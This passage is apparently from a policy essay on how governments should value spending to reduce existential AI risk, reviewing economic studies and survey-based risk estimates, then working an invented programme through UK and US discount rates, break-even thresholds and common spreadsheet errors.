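The error arises because Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes lives look ten times too valuable compared with the cost of saving them. Correcting this has the same effect on his formula as dividing the starting risk by ten. Jones reports that the best level of spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%, so the corrected answer at 1% is also zero. His 8.3% applies to a starting risk of 5%, and his 15.8% to a risk of 10%.

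Future generations matter more after the correction. At a starting risk of 1%, counting one future generation raises optimal spending from zero to about 3% of GDP a year. The average from the simulations is too high for the same reason, but people still cite it. Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited Jones's figure of more than 8% of GDP in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Treasury.

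Some US spending on AI safety could still be justified, because a small budget could pay for the most promising research first. Jones's formula doesn't account for this, since it gives the first dollar almost the same effect as the billionth.

Jones discounts at about 1% a year. Using 7% for the ten-year wait would reduce the value of survival by 44%, slightly less than the effect of halving the starting risk.

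### How much risk faster growth would justify

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of extinction a government should accept in return for an AI boom and how much it should pay to avoid that risk. They compare annual growth of 1.75% without an AI takeover to 5% to 40% after one. Their discount rate covers only impatience, so it corresponds to δ in the Ramsey rule, not to an official headline rate.

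The answer depends mainly on μ, the speed at which extra consumption loses value. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that they find acceptable if AI raises growth to 30% a year:

| μ | Impatience of 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

If μ is 1, welfare rises without limit as people get richer, so a large enough boom can make up for almost any risk. If μ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for the UK, which lies between two values that give very different answers.

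The very low figures also depend on how Growiec and Prettner value life today. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which the formula gives life no value. With μ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's value of $10 million per life implies about 4.5 years of consumption. With his value, the acceptable risk at 3% impatience would be about 20% instead of 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's claim that a government should tolerate almost no risk therefore requires a value of life far above any official one.

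Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what people should pay are less sensitive to the assumed rate of impatience. With μ at 1, growth of 30% and impatience of 3%, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year for ever. At 5% impatience, it is worth 81%. The rate matters much more for later disasters. Avoiding certain extinction in 100 years is worth 92% of consumption at 3% impatience and 27% at 5%. These figures measure the value of removing a risk completely, and the paper does not estimate the cost of doing so.

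### Where the probabilities come from

All these studies rely on judgements of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and few of those judgements concern the next 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord reached his 10% for this century by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk were constant, this would imply about 1% over ten years and 2% over twenty. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at more than 10%, which on the same assumption would imply at least 2% over ten years and 4% over twenty. But the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, because much of the danger may come when AI first matches human abilities.

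The largest survey Jones cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10%. The survey came out in 2024, before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, so officials should not treat it as a current forecast or an estimate for the next decade.

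Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, doubts that such surveys are reliable. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he lists overconfidence and question framing among the possible biases, and quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction designed and funded the survey. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on an earlier survey. But forecasters have also been too cautious about AI. By June 2022, less than a year after one set of forecasts, AI performance on two of four benchmarks was outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely.

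The choice of forecaster can matter more than any official discount rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses results from a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting events) estimated the risk of disasters. For biological catastrophes, the specialists' estimate was 18 times as high as the superforecasters'. In the study, the dangers of scientific research would cancel out its benefits at a risk of 0.16% a year, which is about four times the specialists' estimate and 77 times the superforecasters'.

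Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates do not have to be accurate, because the programme passes a cost-benefit test as long as the risk exceeds some low level. They put the total risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% over the decade, so their programme would have to remove only about one-twentieth of it. If the true risk were 18 times smaller, the programme would have to remove nearly all of it. Their reply therefore works for moderate errors, but not for a disagreement as large as the one in the tournament.

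### How much risk the money removes

None of these studies measures how much AI risk a pound or dollar of safety work removes. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction with a thought experiment. They imagine thousands of worlds that fit the available evidence and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove somewhere between 0% and 99% of the removable risk.

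These assumptions differ widely. If the US spent Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion under the assumptions of Jones's main case, it would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction more than 20 times as large in the risk of a global catastrophe. Part of the gap may be real, because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but neither study has data that could explain the rest.

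A reader made a similar objection to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, whose title claims that funding should be over a thousand times higher. The reader asked how much risk each dollar would remove and pointed out that people in the field often accuse each other of making the danger worse. If some projects do increase the risk, their benefit is negative at any discount rate.

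The usual reply is that the field is so small that good opportunities must remain. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022, and that safety makes up 1% to 3% of AI publications. The field's small size is a reasonable argument for expecting the next few million pounds to achieve more than the average pound in a programme of hundreds of billions, but it does not show how much more, or whether the work reduces risk at all.

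There is better evidence for asteroid defence than for AI safety methods. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. AI researchers can test whether a method makes a particular model behave better, but they cannot yet use that result to estimate how much the method changes the probability of catastrophe.

### From small risks to whole populations

The value of a statistical life is based on evidence about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley extrapolate only moderately beyond that evidence, because their 0.1-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. At $7 million per life, this reduction is worth about $3,850 to each person, which most Americans could pay over a decade. Jones applies the same kind of value to a risk of 1 in 100, where the implied payment exceeds a year's GDP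 per person.

Society may not value preventing extinction as the sum of the individual lives saved. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this using US spending to reduce asteroid risk. She estimates that about $3 billion halved the risk, lowering the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This saves about 4,100 lives on average and implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years from now.

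Chevalier treats a city-destroying asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill everyone in the country, which biases the implied value downward. She also counts only ten years of a risk reduction that she thinks is permanent, which pushes the value up. Past budgets show what Congress was willing to pay, which may be less than voters want. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA.

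Human extinction could also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may accept more risk to themselves than to humanity, because a family or a society can continue after one person dies. No one has measured this difference, so an appraiser who uses the standard value should state that the choice is a practical one.

Chevalier also warns that countries may leave the spending to others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the programme is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

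## A worked appraisal at each official rate

An invented programme shows how far the official discount rates can change a result. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates. In the example, a catastrophe would kill all 70 million of a country's residents, and officials value each life at £2 million. The government pays £1 billion now for a programme that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000.

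The programme saves 700 lives on average, so its benefit before discounting is £1.4 billion. It costs each resident about £14 and gives them a reduction in risk worth £20.

### The benefit at each rate

| Discount rate | Where the rate comes from | Catastrophe in year 10 | Catastrophe in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US spending programmes | £0.71 billion | £0.18 billion |
| 3.5% | UK headline rate until October 2026 | £0.99 billion | £0.50 billion |
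| 3% | UK headline rate now | £1.04 billion | £0.58 billion |
| 2% | US regulations under the revoked 2023 rules | £1.15 billion | £0.77 billion |
| 1.5% | Proposed UK rate for social insurance | £1.21 billion | £0.90 billion |

For a catastrophe in year 10, the programme fails by about £8 million at 3.5% and passes by £42 million at 3%, so the UK's rate cut reverses the result. The programme would also pass at 3.5% if the estimated reduction in risk were 1.01 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. For a catastrophe in year 30, it fails at all five rates.

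The 3.5% row uses the old headline rate, but in its February 2026 Green Book, HM Treasury applied the 1.5% health rate to effects on life as well as health, which gives £1.21 billion in year 10. Freeman and Groom recommended ending that separate rate. If the Treasury has done so and officials keep the value of a life constant, the reform lowers the benefit from £1.21 billion to £1.04 billion, even though the headline rate fell. If officials let the value of a life rise by 1.5% a year with incomes, the benefit is still £1.21 billion.

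An American version of the programme would easily pass at 7%. With 340 million people, $14.2 million per life and the same cut in risk, the benefit before discounting is about $48 billion. Its present value is $24.5 billion for a catastrophe in year 10 and $6.3 billion for one in year 30, compared with a programme cost of $1.35 billion at $1.35 to the pound. The US discount rate is the highest in the table, but the country's larger population and higher value per life more than offset it.

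### The break-even risk reduction

All 70 million lives together have a value of £140 trillion. Without discounting, a £1 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of losing them by 0.71 in 100,000. Discounting raises that threshold:

| Discount rate | Break-even cut, year 10 | Break-even cut, year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.41 in 100,000 | 5.4 in 100,000 |
| 3.5% | 1.01 in 100,000 | 2.0 in 100,000 |
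| 3% | 0.96 in 100,000 | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| 2% | 0.87 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.83 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |

For a catastrophe in year 10, the highest threshold is only 1.7 times the lowest. At every rate, people should support the programme if they believe it would cut the risk by 10 in 100,000 and oppose it if they believe the cut would be 0.1 in 100,000.

It is hard to picture a cut of 1 in 100,000, so officials can also express the threshold as a share of the existing risk. These are the shares that the programme would have to remove if the catastrophe would come in year 10:

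| Chance of catastrophe without the programme | At 7% | At 3% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.001% | Impossible | 96% | 83% |

Changing the discount rate changes the result by at most a factor of 1.7, while each step down the table changes it by a factor of ten. Published estimates could put the programme in very different rows. Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 18 on biological catastrophes alone. The share of the risk that safety work can remove is at least as uncertain.

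HM Treasury also requires officials to correct for optimism by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits, using their department's record of past errors where it has one. If they raise the programme's cost by 20% and lower its benefit by 20%, the threshold at a 3% discount rate rises by half, from 0.96 to 1.44 in 100,000. That is slightly more than the increase from switching the discount rate from 3% to 7%. No department has a record of how well it predicts reductions in AI risk, so any correction to the programme's estimated risk reduction would be a guess.

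A-94 requires a supplementary calculation that adds 25% to the programme's cost to account for the cost of taxation, which raises the threshold at 7% from 1.41 to 1.76 in 100,000. HM Treasury normally leaves the cost of taxation out, because ministers set each department's budget before they choose between individual projects.

Paying for the programme gradually would bring the thresholds closer together, because a high discount rate would then reduce the present value of the cost as well as the benefit. If the government paid £100 million at the end of each year for ten years, the present value of the cost would be £702 million at 7% and £922 million at 1.5%. The thresholds would then be 0.99 and 0.76 in 100,000. This effect matters for bodies such as the AI Security Institute that receive their money year by year.

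### If the catastrophe could come in any year

So far, the catastrophe has had a fixed date. If the same total cut in risk is instead spread evenly over the next 30 years, the programme prevents about 23 expected deaths a year. Its benefit is then £0.58 billion at 7%, £0.91 billion at 3% and £1.12 billion at 1.5%.

The length of the appraisal matters even more than the discount rate. In February 2026 HM Treasury set standard periods of 60 years for infrastructure and 10 years for regulations and most other proposals. A ten-year appraisal would reduce the benefit at 3% from £0.91 billion to £0.40 billion, a fall of more than half. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 7% reduces the benefit by slightly less than half. A ten-year appraisal would also exclude a catastrophe in year 30.

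The Treasury recognises that some projects, including research and development, have effects lasting more than 60 years, and tells officials to agree a suitable appraisal period with the Treasury. A department appraising AI safety research should do this before it starts calculating. It would be wise to do the same for any AI licensing law, since the standard ten-year period for regulations would leave out most of the benefit if the danger is more than ten years away.

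A longer period is justified only if today's work will still reduce the risk in later years. Suppose the programme's effect fades by 10% a year as AI systems change. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit over 30 years is then £0.32 billion, about a third of what it would be if the effect lasted. The discount rate also matters less, because the benefit ranges only from £0.25 billion at 7% to £0.36 billion at 1.5%.

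### Counting later generations

An official can include people who would never be born because of the catastrophe by counting the years of life that residents would live in each future year. The health department values a year in full health at £70,000, so one year of life for 70 million residents is worth £4.9 trillion. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 is therefore worth £49 million for each year of the population's life that the catastrophe would prevent.

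The next table adds up those years over the Treasury's 125-year limit. The first column of figures gives the present value of one unit a year, starting next year. The others give the programme's benefit if the catastrophe would otherwise come now, in year 10 or in year 30. The later it would come, the fewer of the 125 years would be left to lose.

| Discount rate or schedule | One unit a year for 125 years | Benefit, catastrophe now | Year 10 | Year 30 |
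|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14 | £0.70 billion | £0.36 billion | £0.09 billion |
| Old UK schedule | 30 | £1.46 billion | £1.05 billion | £0.56 billion |
| Schedule proposed in 2026 | 35 | £1.70 billion | £1.28 billion | £0.74 billion |
| 2% | 46 | £2.24 billion | £1.80 billion | £1.15 billion |
| Proposed social insurance schedule | 64 | £3.14 billion | £2.69 billion | £1.96 billion |

The discount rate now matters much more than when the official counts only deaths. For a catastrophe in year 10, the highest benefit is nearly eight times the lowest, rather than 1.7 times. For one in year 30, it is 21 times the lowest, rather than about five times.

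This is because the standard method counts the whole loss in the year of the catastrophe, while this method spreads it over every later year and discounts the most distant years most heavily. The first 30 years account for 87% of the 125-year total at 7%, but 37% under the proposed social insurance schedule.

Freeman and Groom call long-term appraisals "hypersensitive" to the discount rate, because an error in the rate compounds each year. A unit of welfare in year 125 is worth 8.4% of its undiscounted value at a 2% rate and 4.6% at a 2.5% rate. Nobody can measure the right rate to within half a percentage point, so officials cannot tell which figure is correct.

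The doubt over the later UK rates matters little here, because if the Treasury kept the old rates after year 30, one unit a year is worth about 33 instead of 35.

Growth in the value of life matters far more. The table values a year of life at a constant £70,000 for 125 years. If that value rises by 1.5% a year with incomes, one unit a year under the proposed standard schedule is worth about 65 instead of 35. This is almost the same as the 64 under the social insurance schedule, because each standard rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than its social insurance equivalent. A department that makes a good case for rising values therefore gains about as much as it would by persuading the Treasury to treat its programme as social insurance.

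The appraisal should not combine rising values with the social insurance schedule. Together they would give 125 years of life a present value of about 156 years. Their assumptions also conflict, because the schedule's low rate is meant for benefits that arrive when people have become poorer, while rising values assume that people have become richer.

This method also assumes a constant population in full health, which overstates the total. It treats an additional year of life for someone alive today as equal to a year for someone who might never exist, which many people reject. An official who uses the method should not add its result to the £1.4 billion but report it separately, because both sums include the remaining years of people already alive.

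### A catastrophe that kills one person in a hundred

Most disasters would leave the great majority of people alive. If the catastrophe would kill 1% of residents, or 700,000 people, the same cut in risk saves seven lives on average. They are worth £14 million before discounting, far less than the programme costs. The table gives the benefit and the break-even cut, in percentage points:

| Discount rate | Benefit, year 10 | Benefit, year 30 | Break-even cut, year 10 | Break-even cut, year 30 |
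|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | £7.1 million | £1.8 million | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 3.5% | £9.9 million | £5.0 million | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3% | £10.4 million | £5.8 million | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2% | £11.5 million | £7.7 million | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1.5% | £12.1 million | £9.0 million | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Each threshold is 100 times as high as before, but it may be easier to reach. A smaller disaster is probably more likely, so there may be more risk to remove. If such a disaster has a 2% chance in year 10 and the programme removes a tenth of that risk, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points and the programme passes at every rate.

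A single programme may also reduce both dangers. Suppose it lowers the chance of the catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 100,000 and the chance of the smaller one by 50 in 100,000. It then saves 1,050 lives on average, worth £2.1 billion before discounting. If both catastrophes would happen in year 10, the benefit discounted at 7% is £1.07 billion. The programme now passes even at 7%, the rate least favourable to it, so an official who considers only extinction can reject a programme that is worth funding.

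Deaths may account for less than half of the damage in the smaller catastrophe. If average consumption is £25,000 a year, a disaster that cut everyone's consumption by 10% for ten years would cost £1.75 trillion before discounting, compared with £1.4 trillion for the 700,000 lives. Avoiding the economic loss is also the part of the benefit that best fits the social insurance rate.

Cutting the chance of the smaller catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 saves 700 lives on average, the same number as the original programme, so the two programmes have equal value under the standard method. Many people would still choose to prevent the catastrophe that kills everyone, because after the smaller one the surviving 99% could rebuild and have children. The appraisal includes this difference only if the official counts later generations or describes them to ministers in words.

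### Comparing a smaller programme

A programme that passes on its own may still be too large. Suppose the department could spend £400 million on the most promising research and lower the chance of the original catastrophe by 0.6 in 100,000. For a catastrophe in year 10, the two options compare like this at a 3% discount rate:

| | Smaller programme | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £400 million | £1,000 million |
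| Cut in risk | 0.6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Present value of the benefit | £625 million | £1,042 million |
| Benefit minus cost | £225 million | £42 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.6 | 1.04 |

The full programme costs £600 million more than the smaller one and adds £417 million of benefits. Even without discounting, the extra benefit would be only £560 million, so the smaller programme is better at every rate in this section.

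HM Treasury suggests asking what would make the preferred option worse than another on the shortlist. Here, the full programme becomes better than the smaller one only if its extra £600 million cuts the risk by at least 0.58 in 100,000, rather than the assumed 0.4. Ministers can ask researchers about the effect of the extra money more easily than about the effect of the whole budget, because the department can list what the extra money would buy.

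The Treasury warns against using these totals to compare projects with different objectives. An official can use them to choose between two AI safety programmes, but should not conclude from a ratio of 1.6 that the smaller programme is better than a bypass with a ratio of 1.5.

### Presenting the result

Ministers do not need the results at all five rates. A British business case that follows Freeman and Groom's advice would show only the result at 3%, and an American one would lead with 7%. Both can give most of their space to the estimates that matter more.

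The appraisal should start with the break-even cut in risk, in words a minister can use. An official could write that this programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in ten years' time by at least 1 in 104,000, which is about 1% of the risk if that risk is 1 in 1,000. The department should then publish its own estimate of the cut and explain where it came from. If it consults outside experts, it should ask for their estimates before telling them the threshold, because otherwise they may just judge whether 1 in 104,000 sounds small.

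HM Treasury requires a calculation of this kind for the preferred option, along with tests of the main assumptions, and wants both included in the results shown to decision makers. For an AI safety programme, the most useful tests would vary the starting risk, the share of that risk the programme removes, the date of the catastrophe and how quickly the programme's effect fades.

Officials can show the undiscounted number of deaths the spending is expected to prevent each year alongside the present value. If the danger is spread over 30 years, that number is 23.

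The main total leaves out some of the programme's effects. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the world, the same cut in risk would save about 82,000 lives on average, 700 of them in the UK. Foreign lives, later generations and national security should each have a separate entry beside the total.

Officials can still tell ministers roughly how large such unpriced benefits would have to be to justify the programme. For a catastrophe in year 30, the programme's benefit at 3% is £423 million less than its cost, so ministers would have to believe that everything outside the total is worth at least that much, or about £6 per resident. The Treasury wants officials to use past evidence to explain whether such a value is likely. There is no past evidence on human extinction, so officials would have to rely on surveys or ministers' own judgement, and say so.

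### How errors show themselves

With probabilities this small, a slip can change the result a hundredfold without looking odd on a spreadsheet. These are some common mistakes for the original programme, with the catastrophe in year 10 and a correct answer of £1.04 billion at 3%:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Entering 0.001% as 0.001 | £104 billion |
| Adding 2% inflation to the discount rate | £0.86 billion |
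| Adding the value of later generations to the value of deaths prevented | £2.32 billion |
| Discounting at 1.5% and also raising the value of a life by 2% a year | £1.47 billion |
| Reporting the most likely benefit instead of the average | Zero |

The last mistake is easy to make because HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value. This programme makes no difference in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so its most likely benefit is zero. The Treasury also allows officials to use an expected value, which is the right choice here. It warns that ordinary ranges often fail to capture rare disasters, and a 90% confidence interval for this programme would run from zero to zero.

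Dividing the benefit by the population reveals the misplaced decimal point. A benefit of £104 billion is nearly £1,500 per resident, but the official value of removing a 1-in-100,000 risk is only £20 per resident. The benefit also can never exceed the starting risk multiplied by £140 trillion, because a programme cannot remove more risk than exists.

If the value of a life is constant, the present value must be lower than the undiscounted £1.4 billion, and it must be lower still for a later catastrophe. A result of £1.47 billion therefore means that the calculation includes some growth in values. That can be legitimate, but the official should be able to find the growth rate and confirm that the discount rate does not already account for it.

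If the discount rate includes the risk of the AI catastrophe itself, the total will be somewhat too low but still plausible, and an official can find the mistake only by checking what the rate contains. Adding inflation to the rate is just as hard to spot from the total, but comparing the discount factors with a published table helps. HM Treasury's February 2026 tables give a year-10 factor of 0.7089 at 3.5% and 0.8617 at 1.5%. At 3%, the factor should be 0.7441.
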